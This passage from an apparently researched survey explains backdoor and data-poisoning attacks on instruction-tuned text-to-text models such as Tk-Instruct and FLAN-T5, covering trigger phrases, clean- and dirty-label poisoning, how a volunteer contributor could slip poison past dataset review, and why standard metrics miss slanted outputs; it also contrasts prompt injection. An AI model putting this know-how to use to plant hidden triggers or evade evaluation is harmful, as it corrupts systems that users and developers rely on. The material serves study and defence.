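# Backdoor and data-poisoning attacks on instruction-tuned text-to-text language models

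## Text-to-text models, instruction tuning and how poisoned data gets in

A backdoor in a language model is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The trigger can be a rare word, a person's name, a writing style or a whole instruction. One way to plant a backdoor is data poisoning, which means adding or altering training examples so that the model trained on them misbehaves. Instruction-tuned language models are vulnerable to poisoning because their developers collect examples of hundreds or thousands of tasks, often from strangers, and a few bad examples are hard to spot among so many.

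*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) and *Instructions as Backdoors* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) both demonstrated such attacks on descendants of T5, a text-to-text model from Google. T5's design explains much about what those attacks can do.

### How T5 turns every task into text

A text-to-text model, also called a sequence-to-sequence model, maps an input text to an output text. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, used this format for every language task they studied, with a short prefix to specify the task. For translation, the input is "translate English to German: That is good." and the desired output is "Das ist gut." For summarization, the input is a news article and the output is a summary. For question answering, the input is a question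 and a passage that contains the answer. For one classification task, the input is two sentences and the output is the word "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral". Similarity scores between 1 and 5 are also written as text, so 2.57 is rounded to the string "2.6".

The model first splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of 32,000) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The encoder is a stack of similar layers, each of which recomputes every vector as a weighted mixture of the vectors around it, so that every token can draw on the whole input. The decoder then produces the output one token at a time. At each step it uses the tokens it has already produced and the encoder's final vectors to assign a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The baseline version had 12 layers in the encoder and 12 in the decoder, with about 220 million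 weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and the largest version had 11 billion weights.

Raffel and colleagues trained the model in two stages. In pretraining, they removed 15% of the tokens from passages of web text and trained the model to restore them. In fine-tuning, they gave it task inputs with the desired outputs and adjusted the weights to make those outputs more probable. Fine-tuning includes no check for malicious outputs, so it trains the model to produce them too if they are in the data.

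The text-to-text format also gives an attacker more outputs to choose from, because the model can produce any string, while an ordinary classifier can only pick a label from a fixed list. Raffel and colleagues decided to count an answer like "hamburger" to a classification question as an error, though they never saw one in practice. In one set of experiments by Wan and colleagues, the trigger pushed the model's verdicts towards "positive". In another, it made the model output junk, often a single letter, on many kinds of task.

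### Instruction tuning: Tk-Instruct and FLAN-T5

Raffel and colleagues mostly fine-tuned a separate copy of T5 for each task. Instruction tuning instead trains one copy on many tasks, each with a plain-language instruction and example inputs and outputs. Researchers hope the model will then handle a held-out task, one used only for testing, from its instruction alone.

*Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) introduced one of the largest public datasets for instruction tuning, with 1,616 tasks of 76 types in 55 languages and about 5 million examples. Eighty-eight contributors supplied the tasks, some in response to a public call and some as coursework. Wang and colleagues trained T5 on the dataset to produce Tk-Instruct. On 119 held-out English tasks, the version with 11 billion weights beat InstructGPT, an OpenAI model with 175 billion, by 9.9 points on ROUGE-L, which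 measures overlap with a reference answer. This result was striking in 2022 and explains why Tk-Instruct became a natural test subject for poisoning research.

FLAN-T5, also from 2022, is Google's counterpart. In *The Flan Collection*, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) describe its training data as 1,836 tasks and some 15 million examples, merged from several earlier public datasets. By their count, it includes 1,556 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, so a task file that one volunteer wrote could end up in the training data of both model families. Longpre and colleagues also found that performance on held-out tasks kept rising as they added tasks, up to the full 1,836, for every model size but the smallest. This gives developers a reason to keep adding data from more sources.

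### Their place in 2025 and 2026

Most language models in use today, such as Llama and GPT, are decoder-only. They have no separate encoder and treat input and output as one text, which they continue token by token. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, says that decoder-only models have largely replaced encoder-decoder models for general purposes, though encoder-decoder models can still perform better where input and output are clearly distinct.

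The older encoder-decoder design may not have lost to decoder-only models on merit. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, trained both kinds from scratch at sizes from about 150 million to 8 billion weights. The encoder-decoder models did much worse on new tasks before instruction tuning, but afterwards they matched the decoder-only models and were more efficient to run. The tuning again used the FLAN collection, so data contributed in 2022 or earlier was still shaping new models three years later.

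New encoder-decoder models still appear, mostly small ones. *Encoder-Decoder Gemma* (2025) introduced a way to convert Google's decoder-only Gemma models into encoder-decoders. Zhang, Suganthan and colleagues (2025), in *T5Gemma 2*, extended it to images and long documents, with up to 4 billion weights each in the encoder and decoder. Microsoft's *Introducing Mu language model* (2025) describes a 330-million-weight encoder-decoder, then in preview for testers, that turns typed requests into changes to Windows settings. On one laptop chip, it generated text 4.7 times as fast as a decoder-only model of similar size.

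T5 is still useful when fine-tuned for a specific task. In *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models*, Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues (2026) compared a fine-tuned T5-large with much larger prompted models at turning database facts into sentences. T5-large had the best overlap with human-written references on two of three benchmarks, but it garbled or dropped facts more often. On one benchmark, an automatic judge found unfaithful content in 17.5% of its outputs, against 4.5% to 9.7% for the prompted models.

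Results on Tk-Instruct and FLAN-T5 therefore apply directly to a fairly narrow class of current systems. How far they carry over to decoder-only models needs to be tested case by case. Xu and colleagues began this testing by including LLaMA2 and GPT-2 in their experiments.

### From a contributor to a model

Suppose a volunteer submits a task on film reviews to Super-NaturalInstructions. The file contains a definition ("Decide whether the review is positive or negative"), a few worked examples of right and wrong answers, and the instances, each with an input and one or more acceptable outputs. One instance might pair "The plot drags, but the leads are a joy to watch" with "positive". Real tasks in the dataset average about 3,100 instances.

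The volunteer submits the file through GitHub. An automatic test checks for missing fields, duplicate instances and badly unbalanced labels. One or two experienced contributors then assess the instruction for clarity and completeness, usually over four to six rounds. For English tasks, paid crowdworkers also comment on typos and unclear wording. After the task is added to the dataset, model developers join the definition, two worked examples and the review into a single input text, and train the model to produce "positive". Anyone who downloads the model gets the resulting weights.

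An outsider could interfere with the instance at three places.

- **The instruction.** Xu and colleagues changed nothing else: the review and its answer stayed as they were, and a reworded instruction served as the trigger.
- **The input.** The outsider can supply reviews that contain the trigger phrase, each with its correct answer. Wan and colleagues tested this.
- **The output.** The outsider can write "positive" beside a hostile review that contains the trigger phrase. Wan and colleagues tested this as well.

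In Super-NaturalInstructions, each task has a single definition and human review concentrates on it, so reviewers would probably notice a strange instruction. The instances get much less attention. In one experiment, Wan and colleagues spread about 100 poisoned examples over 36 tasks, or roughly three per task. A reviewer who samples a few dozen of a task's 3,100 instances will very likely miss all three, and three altered answers are too few to fail a label-balance test. A poisoned instruction is harder to spot in other collections. PromptSource, from which Xu and colleagues took their clean instructions, has around 2,000 instructions for 176 tasks, so an oddly worded one would sit among about ten others for the same task.

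Poisoning can also enter through sources other than volunteer datasets. Wan and colleagues point out that OpenAI trained InstructGPT partly on prompts that customers had typed into its website. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) add ready-made models from third parties to these sources. They consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet all such material. Attackers have already poisoned deployed systems, including Gmail's spam filter and Microsoft's Tay chatbot.

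### Poisoning, backdoors and prompt injection

Poisoning is a way of interfering with training, and a backdoor is one possible result. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, also lists poisoning that makes a model worse overall and poisoning aimed at a few specific inputs, neither of which needs a trigger. An attacker who can edit a model's weights or training code can also install a backdoor without poisoning any data. Reese and colleagues, who call backdoors "trojans", warn that models also learn accidental shortcuts from ordinary data, and that these behave much like planted triggers, so a suspicious reaction to a phrase does not prove that anyone planted a backdoor.

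Clean-label poisoning uses examples whose outputs are correct, while dirty-label poisoning uses examples whose outputs are wrong. (For a text-to-text model, the "label" is the output text.) Clean-label examples are stealthier because someone checking the outputs finds nothing to correct, and they keep their effect even if the developer discards the outputs and has the inputs relabelled. Dirty-label examples give the attacker more freedom, and they suit cases where the developer takes in user data automatically, without review.

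Backdoors are easily confused with prompt injection, which Vassilev and colleagues classify separately. In prompt injection, the attacker puts an instruction into the text that a model processes while in use, such as a hidden line in a web page telling it to disregard its user. This can work even when the model's weights are sound. A backdoor is in the weights themselves. Its trigger often looks harmless, and a clean model would treat the same text normally. Running the suspect input through a clean copy of the model separates the two, because a backdoor's effect disappears while an injection may still work. The triggers of Xu and colleagues look like a borderline case because they are themselves instructions, but they are still backdoors, since their effect comes from what the model learned in training.

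Deleting an injected line ends the injection attack, whereas deleting a trigger from one input leaves the backdoor in the model for later inputs to activate. This durability also has a legitimate use: a model's owner can plant a secret trigger as a fingerprint.

### What the attacker can do

Wan and colleagues state the usual assumption that the attacker can place a few examples, perhaps 50 to 500, in a much larger pool of clean ones. The attacker has no access to the target model's weights, does not run the training and cannot choose the rest of the data.

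An attacker without access to the weights can still train a similar model, because T5 and the instruction datasets are public, and use it to judge which examples are promising, as Wan and colleagues did. They call this a black-box attack, but Vassilev and colleagues reserve that term for an attacker with little or no knowledge of the system. Under their definition, the attack is closer to a grey-box one.

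"A few among many" can describe very different shares of the training data. For their experiments on positive and negative verdicts, Wan and colleagues trained on ten datasets with about 500 examples each, so 100 poisoned examples made up around 2% of the total. The same 100 would be 0.002% of the 5 million examples in Super-NaturalInstructions. Xu and colleagues tested shares as low as 1%. Whether the number of poisoned examples or their share matters more is an empirical question.

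An attacker who has poisoned the training data needs no further access to the model if the trigger is a politician's name, because ordinary users will type the name themselves. If the trigger is a nonsense word, somebody has to insert it, so the attacker must also control the inputs at the time of use. Vassilev and colleagues, writing about predictive systems, say that a backdoor attack requires control of both the training data and the test inputs, but this is true only of the second kind of trigger.

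### Measuring a backdoor

Researchers report clean accuracy and attack success rate. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs, without the trigger, that the model gets right. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which it gives the output the attacker wanted. Xu and colleagues compute attack success rate only on inputs whose correct answer differs from that output. If the attacker wants "positive", for example, they leave out good reviews, because a model without a backdoor would normally label those "positive" too.

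In a hypothetical example, an attacker wants the model to label every film review containing the trigger "positive". The test set has 200 reviews, half positive and half negative. The testers first run all 200 unchanged, then add the trigger to the 100 negative ones and run those again.

| Result | Unpoisoned model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews labelled correctly, no trigger | 96 of 100 | 96 of 100 |
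| Negative reviews labelled correctly, no trigger | 94 of 100 | 94 of 100 |
| Negative reviews with trigger labelled "positive" | 7 of 100 | 98 of 100 |
| Clean accuracy | (96 + 94) / 200 = 95% | (96 + 94) / 200 = 95% |
| Attack success rate | 7 / 100 = 7% | 98 / 100 = 98% |

The unpoisoned model scores 7% because it makes ordinary mistakes, and any reported success rate should be compared with a baseline like this. Both models have the same clean accuracy because the ordinary test never activates the backdoor. The test is also unlikely to reveal the backdoor by chance. If the trigger occurred naturally in one review in 1,000, a test set of 200 would contain no triggered review about 82% of the time, and a single one would lower accuracy by at most half a percentage point. A larger test set would contain more triggered reviews, but their effect on overall accuracy would be just as small.

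A developer can compute clean accuracy at any time, but computing the attack success rate requires knowing the trigger, and outside an experiment only the attacker knows it.

On a standard set of film reviews, Xu and colleagues measured a clean accuracy of 95.6% for an unpoisoned FLAN-T5. A model poisoned with their most effective instruction trigger had the same clean accuracy, and the attack succeeded 99.3% of the time. When they instead used rare words inserted in the reviews as the trigger, the attack succeeded only 5.1% of the time, and clean accuracy was 95.9%.

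## Early experiments on translation and summarization models

Attack success is harder to measure for translation and summarization than for labeling film reviews, where testers can count how often the model outputs the attacker's label. A text has many good translations and summaries, so an output can differ from the reference, or even serve the attacker, and still be good. Researchers first have to decide what counts as success, which could be one wrong word in an otherwise faithful translation, a fixed sentence unrelated to the input, or a summary that is accurate but more flattering than it would otherwise have been. Clean accuracy is just as hard to define because there is no single right output.

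Experiments published between 2020 and 2023 applied all of these definitions to models trained for a single task. Those models are now old, but the measurement problems arise in any model that generates text, including Tk-Instruct and FLAN-T5.

### BLEU and ROUGE

Translation researchers have long reported BLEU in place of accuracy. As Papineni (2002) describes it, the score counts how many words of a machine translation also occur in a professional one, does the same for longer word sequences, and averages the results. In the standard version, the sequences run up to four words and the average is geometric:

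BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of the output's single words that match the reference, p₂ is the share of its two-word sequences that match, and so on. BP is the brevity penalty, which lowers the score if the output is shorter than the reference and otherwise equals 1. Without it, a model could score well by producing only a few words that were likely to match.

The usual measure for summaries is ROUGE, a family of scores that *ROUGE* (2004) introduced to measure the overlap between a machine's summary and human-written ones. ROUGE-1 compares single words, ROUGE-2 compares word pairs, and ROUGE-L measures the longest matching sequence. Papers usually multiply BLEU and ROUGE scores by 100.

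Neither score depends on what the words mean. Suppose the reference translation is "She ordered an iced coffee and sat by the window", and two models produce these outputs:

| Output | BLEU | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| She ordered a hot coffee and sat by the window | 58 | 80 |
| She ordered an iced coffee and took a seat near the window | 47 | 73 |

The first output has the wrong drink but scores higher on both measures because it copies more of the reference's wording. In practice, researchers compute BLEU over a whole test set, so a wrong word in a few sentences barely changes the score. If the test set doesn't contain the trigger, the wrong word never appears.

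*Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026) found that two learned metrics, MetricX and COMET, agreed with human judges far better than BLEU, which was close to random for translation from Spanish into Esperanto. A learned metric might well penalise the hot coffee more heavily, but it also requires a test sentence that contains the trigger.

### Mistranslating a chosen phrase

In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020), Wallace, Zhao and colleagues trained a German-English translation model from scratch on about 160,000 sentence pairs plus a few poisoned ones. In one experiment they tried to make the model translate the German for "iced coffee" as "hot coffee", and in another they tried to turn "beef burger" into "fish burger". They evaluated the results by hand. They wrote 36 German sentences containing the trigger phrase and checked each translation for the exact target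 phrase, giving no credit for paraphrases.

When the poisoned pairs openly contained both phrases, a little over 30 pairs (about 0.02% of the training data) were enough for the attack to succeed every time. Wallace and colleagues also tried concealed examples that avoided words such as "iced" and "hot", so that a developer could not find the examples by searching for those words. The attack only began to work with more than 50 concealed examples, and with 150 it succeeded a little over 40% of the time.

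The same researchers had more success poisoning a sentiment classifier, where 50 concealed examples made a film title trigger the wrong label 49% of the time. They suggest that translation resists poisoning because each input largely determines its output. Although a sentence about iced coffee has many good translations, nearly all of them mention iced coffee. The explanation is plausible, but the two experiments also used different models and datasets, so they don't establish that this caused the difference.

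### Slanted outputs and meta-backdoors

In *Spinning Sequence-to-Sequence Models with Meta-Backdoors*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021) tried to make a backdoored model produce outputs that a reader might accept. They trained BART, an encoder-decoder model like T5, to summarize BBC news normally unless the article mentioned a chosen name, in which case the summary became more positive. Their *Spinning Language Models* (2021) extended the attack to translation and to other kinds of slant, such as negative or insulting language.

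They call the result a meta-backdoor. An ordinary backdoor targets a specific output, such as the label "positive", whereas a meta-backdoor targets any output that passes a test. The test is a function that assigns 1 or 0 to any text. For a positive slant, it is a sentiment classifier. When the trigger is present, the output should pass the test and still be a good answer to the original task, which is possible only if the task has several acceptable answers. A summary of a mixed article can emphasize the good news and still be fair, but a classifier that labels a hostile review "positive" is wrong.

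One test article was about a lion that had escaped from a South African park. The original model's summary had a ROUGE-1 score of 47.6. With the trigger inserted, a positively slanted model produced a summary saying that "a badass lion" had escaped, which scored slightly higher, at 48.5. A negatively slanted model added that a lion had mauled a woman a week earlier. This was true and came from the article, but the attack had happened at a different park.

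The attackers here controlled the training process. Poisoning the data alone would have required many slanted summaries, and none would exist for a new politician or product. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov instead used the sentiment classifier to score the summarizer's outputs during training, and trained the summarizer to optimize both that score and the usual training objective.

The experiments measured the slant by comparing the modified model's outputs with and without the trigger, and comparing both with the original model's outputs. The classifier was used to calculate the share of outputs with the desired sentiment, and ROUGE or BLEU scores served as a proxy for output quality.

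| | Original model | Slanted model, no trigger | Slanted model, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries rated positive | 41.2% | 40.3% | 65.3% |
| Summary quality (ROUGE-1) | 41.7 | 41.9 | 40.2 |
| German-English translations with the target sentiment | 31.2% | 31.5% | 53.6% |
| Translation quality (BLEU) | 39.4 | 39.4 | 32.1 |

The backdoor raised the share of positive summaries by 24 percentage points over the original model. The slant reduced summary quality only slightly, but it lowered translation BLEU by 7.3 points. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov attribute the translation drop mainly to the short texts in the data, where changing one word can alter the meaning. The drop is also consistent with the suggestion by Wallace and colleagues that translation allows less freedom than summarization.

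Repeating the experiment on patents produced a much bigger change, which ROUGE scores barely reflected. The original model's patent summaries were positive 83.6% of the time. Without any trigger, the slanted model's were positive only 44.3% of the time, probably because the training method also pushed untriggered outputs away from the target sentiment. ROUGE-1 fell by just 0.7 points, so anyone relying on that score would have concluded that the model's ordinary behaviour was intact.

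Later summarization studies score such changes separately. *Attacks against Abstractive Text Summarization Models through Lead Bias and Influence Functions* (2024) measured how often sentences in a summary reversed the sentiment of the matching sentences in the source. Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, added checks for factual errors and for how summaries portray demographic groups. They poisoned nine models, including T5-Small and FLAN-T5-Large, and found that the summaries changed in these ways while ROUGE scores stayed normal. Their poisoning had no trigger, so a tester could have found the damage by running these checks on summaries of ordinary articles, whereas finding a backdoor also requires an input that contains the trigger.

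Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used the same classifier to guide the training and to grade the results, which weakens their sentiment figures. A model can score well with a classifier without producing convincing spin. In a further experiment with GPT-2, a decoder-only model, the classifier rated 94.4% of triggered outputs positive, but the published samples repeat the word "fantastic" in places where it makes little sense. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov left it to future work to test whether slanted text persuades readers.

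Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, used a separate language model as the judge. They planted slants in decoder-only Llama 2 chat models, again with full control of training. On a scale of negativity from 0 to 1, the unmodified 7-billion-weight model scored 0.13 on the chosen topics. The strongest negative attack raised this to 0.61 on one topic, while the best positive attack only lowered it to 0.10, because the model was already so positive that there was little room to make it more positive. The BBC summaries started out mostly negative, and a positive slant shifted 24% of those outputs, compared with about 15% for a negative slant. A small measured effect can therefore reflect the model's starting point more than a weak attack.

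Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also tested a version that worked through data alone. They had a slanted model write about 80,000 summaries and added them to 204,000 clean examples. A fresh model trained on the mixture gave positive summaries 53.7% of the time when the trigger was present, about half the effect of the direct attack. The poisoned summaries made up over a quarter of the training data, far more than a volunteer contributor could likely supply.

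### Producing a set word or sentence

Chen, Cheng and Huang (2023), in *Backdoor Learning on Sequence to Sequence Models*, again studied attacks that use small amounts of poisoned data. They objected that the phrase pairs used by Wallace and colleagues were close in meaning, and tried instead to link a trigger to an unrelated output. Their trigger was a surname, and their first target was a derogatory word for a group of people. They tested translation on English-German and English-Czech data from WMT'17, a standard collection, and summarization on CNN-DM, a set of news articles with summaries.

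An attack counted as successful if the target word appeared anywhere in the output. The English-German results, for a training set of 4.5 million sentence pairs, were as follows:

| Poisoned share of training data | Success, model trained from scratch | Success, pretrained model fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% (about 900 pairs) | 90.3% | 31.3% |
| 0.1% | 92.5% | 68.3% |
| 0.2% | 96.7% | 76.5% |

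These six models had BLEU scores between 27.95 and 27.99, compared with 28.01 for a clean model. Retraining with a different random seed usually changes BLEU by more than that. Any reader of German would still notice the slur at once if the test set contained the trigger.

The results in the last column may mean that earlier clean training protects a model, but they may also come from shorter fine-tuning. The pretrained model had already learned to translate from clean data, and Chen and colleagues think it struggled to pick up an unfamiliar word pair. However, they also fine-tuned it for only a tenth as many steps as they trained the other model, so it had much less exposure to the poisoned pairs. The experiment can't separate the two explanations. Pretraining didn't give much protection in summarization, where a pretrained BART-large reached 61.2% with 0.02% of the data poisoned, or about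 57 articles.

These rates come from only 91 sentences, the ones in the WMT test set where the surname could suitably be inserted as the object. Chen and colleagues therefore collected 1,000 tweets that already contained the surname. At the 0.02% level, the attack worked on 88.3% of the tweets for the model trained from scratch and 17.3% for the fine-tuned one, so the large gap between the models was not due to the small test set.

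Getting the model to produce a whole sentence, an extremist slogan, was harder. The surname alone rarely triggered it until the researchers added more training examples. In the best version, the attack succeeded 99.5% of the time when the surname opened the input, 28.5% when it came last and 53.3% on the tweets. Some successes were only partial, since the slogan sometimes appeared in the middle of an otherwise normal translation. The researchers also tried a third target, making the model stop writing when it reached the surname. This worked in 56.7% of test sentences when the name was the second word and in none when it was the first. The attack success rate for open-ended output therefore depends heavily on where the testers put the trigger and how much of the target they require.

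Test results also depend on which triggers the testers try. Chen and colleagues poisoned three surnames with the same ending, then found 12 other words with that ending that activated the backdoor, though none had been a trigger in training. Testing only the original names would have missed these words.

One variant failed altogether. Chen and colleagues tried to avoid any visibly wrong sentence pairs. They put the surname in some English sentences and left the German translations unchanged, and they put the target word in other German sentences and left the English originals unchanged. The model never connected the surname to the target word. It followed the examples, translating the surname as if it were "him" and translating "him" as the target word.

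### From one task to many instructions

The failed variant shows how narrowly a translation model can learn. Even the successful word attack may have taught the model little more than a wrong translation for one name. In an instruction-tuned model, the same name might appear in a sentence to translate, a review to classify or a passage to answer questions about. Single-task experiments can't show whether a backdoor planted through translation examples would activate in all of these, only when the instruction asks for a translation, or not at all because training on the clean tasks reinforces the name's ordinary use.

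The instruction can also change which attacks are possible. For example, an attack that slants the model's output can affect a paragraph about a politician, but not an answer giving the politician's year of birth. Thota and Nilizadeh included an instruction-tuned model, FLAN-T5-Large, but they fine-tuned and tested it only on summarization, so their experiments don't show how attacks vary with the instruction.

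Multilingual translation is an intermediate case, because an attack can spread between language pairs while the task remains translation. The attack in *Backdoor Attack on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2024) poisons data for one language pair, typically one with little training data, to affect translation between other languages. There is less research on effects that spread from one task to another. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) counted only 20 papers on whether poisoning carries over to new tasks. Wan and colleagues ran one of the early tests, looking for effects on tasks they had never poisoned.

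## Experiments in which poisoned examples affect tasks that were never poisoned

An instruction-tuned model can do tasks that its training data never included. Wan and colleagues tested whether a backdoor trigger planted in a few training tasks would also disrupt held-out tasks. They trained T5 with Tk-Instruct's set-up and ran two experiments. In the verdict experiment, they tried to push the model towards favourable answers on tasks that judge a text as good or bad. In the all-task experiment, they tried to make it fail at tasks of any kind.

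The attack did not alter the task definition or the two worked examples in each input, so even a test input containing the trigger came with two clean demonstrations of the task.

### Shifting verdicts on thirteen held-out tasks

For the verdict experiment, Wan and colleagues trained on ten datasets, five about sentiment (is this review positive or negative?) and five about toxicity (is this comment insulting or offensive?). They divided the poisoned examples evenly among three of the sentiment datasets and two of the toxicity datasets, and left the other five clean. They arbitrarily chose "James Bond" as the trigger. The target output was the favourable answer for the task, such as "positive" for a review or "not toxic" for a comment.

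They then tested the model on thirteen held-out tasks. Four concerned the sentiment of tweets and of product and food reviews, and nine concerned hate speech, threats, obscenity and similar abuse. They used only texts whose correct answer was unfavourable, inserted the trigger into each one, and counted how often the model gave the favourable answer.

With 100 dirty-label examples, the model with 3 billion weights gave favourable answers to inputs containing the trigger phrase 92.8% of the time, averaged over the thirteen tasks that were never poisoned. Clean-label examples were less effective, with rates of 55.6% for 100 examples, 71.6% for 200 and 77.6% for 400. Accuracy on ordinary inputs did not change. Other phrases also worked as triggers for favourable answers, including the insult "this talentless actor". When the researchers made "James Bond" a trigger for unfavourable answers instead,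 the rate was 81%.

The held-out tasks were new to the model but similar to the training tasks. All thirteen asked for a good-or-bad verdict, and the training data included poisoned examples in both sentiment and toxicity tasks. The experiment therefore shows that the effect of poisoning can spread from insult detection to threat detection, or from film reviews to food reviews, but not that poisoning film reviews alone would affect threat detection.

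A side comparison suggests that poisoning spreads less easily to less similar tasks. Wan and colleagues, who normally selected their poisoned examples, compared 100 selected dirty-label examples with 100 random ones. The random examples did better on held-out sentiment tasks (83.8% against 69.2%) but much worse on held-out toxicity tasks (37.7% against 70.7%), which differ more from one another. How far the poisoning spreads therefore depends on which examples the attacker uses as well as how many. The selected examples scored around 70% on both groups of tasks, well below the 92.8% in the main result for the same number of examples, and Wan and colleagues don't explain the difference.

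### Making the model fail at any task

The all-task experiment was a stricter test of spread. It used the standard division of Super-NaturalInstructions into 756 training tasks and 119 held-out English tasks, in which the held-out tasks belong to categories that are absent from training. If writing titles is a held-out category, for example, the model has never trained on any title-writing task. (Wan and colleagues write of "hundreds" of affected held-out tasks, but the set has 119.)

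The researchers poisoned between 2 and 72 of the training tasks, with 5 to 20 poisoned examples in each. Because translation, summarization and question answering have no favourable answer in common, they tried using either a random word or the trigger phrase as the wrong output. The trigger phrase was meant to teach the model to repeat that phrase whenever it appeared.

To measure the damage, the researchers scored the model on the original test inputs, inserted the trigger, and scored it again. They used exact match for some tasks and ROUGE-L for others. An unpoisoned model also loses an average of 8.1 points in this test, because changing a name in an article can make the reference summary wrong, so only a larger drop is evidence of poisoning.

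Training the model to repeat the trigger lowered its score by an average of 39.3 points, compared with 20.0 for random words. On question-rewriting tasks, the drop was almost 70 points. Without the trigger, the poisoned model scored 47.4 and the unpoisoned one 46.2, so ordinary testing would not have exposed the attack.

However, the model rarely repeated the phrase as the poisoned examples had taught it to. It often produced a single letter or stopped at once, and its outputs averaged two characters, compared with about 27 for the unpoisoned model. Wan and colleagues found this surprising and offered no explanation. An attacker who wanted to make the model useless for any text about a certain politician would have succeeded, but one who wanted it to output a particular phrase would mostly have failed. The large drop in scores does not distinguish between these outcomes.

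### The effect of task diversity

In a further test, Wan and colleagues kept the total at 756 poisoned examples and varied the number of tasks that contained them.

| Training tasks poisoned | Poisoned examples per task | Drop in score with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8.1 |
| 2 | 378 | 10.6 |
| 18 | 42 | 8.0 to 43.5, depending on the run |
| 36 | 21 | 42.9 to 46.0, depending on the run |

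Concentrating all the poisoned examples in two tasks added only 2.5 points to the drop seen in an unpoisoned model. Spreading them over 36 tasks consistently added about 35 points or more. The number of poisoned examples per task mattered much less, as five in each poisoned task still gave an average drop of 38.8 points. In their introduction, Wan and colleagues give 100 examples over 36 tasks as an illustration, but 36 tasks with five or more examples each would need at least 180.

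A volunteer who contributed one task to a public dataset and filled it with poisoned examples would probably have almost no effect on held-out tasks of other kinds. The 88 contributors to Super-NaturalInstructions supplied about 18 tasks each on average, and with 18 poisoned tasks, the attack sometimes worked very well and sometimes not at all. Poisoning 36 tasks would take an unusually prolific contributor, several accomplices, or access to a collection that others merge into their own.

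### Why the link to a phrase outweighs earlier learning and spreads

One hundred poisoned examples can override what a model learned from an enormous amount of web text because pretraining gives the model little reason to treat the trigger, a film character's name, as good or bad. The name appears in both praise and complaints. The poisoned examples all link it to the same sentiment, and few of the clean examples contain it. The poisoned examples may therefore be only 2% of the training data but nearly all of the data that mentions the trigger, so almost nothing in the fine-tuning data counteracts them.

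Dirty-label examples teach the link between the name and the label more strongly because the rest of the text points to the opposite answer. If a negative review is labelled "positive", the model can fit that label only by giving the name more weight than all the negative words. In a favourable review with the same label, the praise already accounts for the answer, so the name contributes less.

This reasoning doesn't fully explain the result for "this talentless actor", a phrase whose ordinary meaning is negative. Wan and colleagues take that result as evidence that fine-tuning can quickly overwrite knowledge from pretraining. They also suggest that this happens faster in larger models, although model size had the opposite effect in the all-task experiment.

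The association spreads to other tasks because the model uses the same weights for all of them. Detecting insults and judging film reviews both require the model to work out whether a text is friendly or hostile, and training on many such tasks encourages it to reuse the same internal features. If the poisoned examples teach the model to associate the name with friendly text, every task that relies on those features is affected, including tasks the attacker has never seen.

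The 119 held-out tasks in the all-task experiment share no such judgment, but they all require the model to read an instruction and apply it to a text. If only two tasks contain poison, the model can learn an exception that applies to just those two. When 36 dissimilar tasks contain it, a simpler solution is a single rule to ignore the instruction whenever the name appears, and that rule would carry over to any new instruction. This explanation fits the task-diversity results well, but it remains a plausible interpretation because Wan and colleagues measured only the model's outputs, not its internal workings.

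### Limits of the two experiments

Software created the triggered test inputs by replacing names in existing texts, so one passage about a naval battle ended up with a gunboat called James Bond. The researchers built the poisoned training examples the same way, so the model may have learned to react partly to a name that doesn't fit its surroundings. The attack might work less well on a real review of a Bond film, where the name does fit. Evidence from translation experiments by Chen and colleagues is mixed. Switching from inserted surnames to naturally occurring ones barely affected the attack's success rate on one model but almost halved it on another.

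Results also varied widely between training runs. With 18 poisoned tasks, the same design produced anything from no effect to a near-maximal one. In the verdict experiment, the attack's effect on the largest model did not grow steadily as the researchers added poison, and the trend for the 3-billion-weight model was mostly smooth only after they averaged three runs. A single figure such as 92.8% is therefore better read as "most of the time" than as a precise rate.

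All the models were versions of T5 trained in the Tk-Instruct style, and other families can react quite differently to the same poison. Qiang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Poison Large Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, put 40 examples with a rare-word trigger into the training data of both FLAN-T5 and the decoder-only Llama 2. They then measured accuracy on negative film reviews that contained the trigger:

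| Model | No poisoning | Rare-word poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 96.5% | 3.1% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion weights | 96.1% | 17.3% |
| FLAN-T5, 3 billion weights | 94.5% | 97.6% |
| FLAN-T5, 11 billion weights | 96.1% | 96.1% |

The rare word had no effect on FLAN-T5, which is consistent with the weak result Xu and colleagues got from rare words on the same model family. But a different kind of trigger in the same study cut FLAN-T5's accuracy on these reviews to about 8%. The study tested each task separately, so it did not measure whether the effects of poisoning spread to other tasks, but it shows that a result for one combination of trigger and model family may not hold for another.

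Finally, both experiments assume that the poison is already in the training data. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that getting it there is a real obstacle for an attacker. OpenAI trained InstructGPT on only a small fraction of users' queries, so any one person's text would probably not have been included. The all-task attack's outputs are also visibly wrong, since anyone who read a poisoned example would see a question answered with an irrelevant name. The clean-label version of the verdict attack avoids this second problem.

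### Later tests on text-to-text models

Few researchers have followed up this line of work. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* found only four papers that use instruction tuning to poison a concept, including the one by Wan and colleagues. Later tests on text-to-text models have covered narrower kinds of spread.

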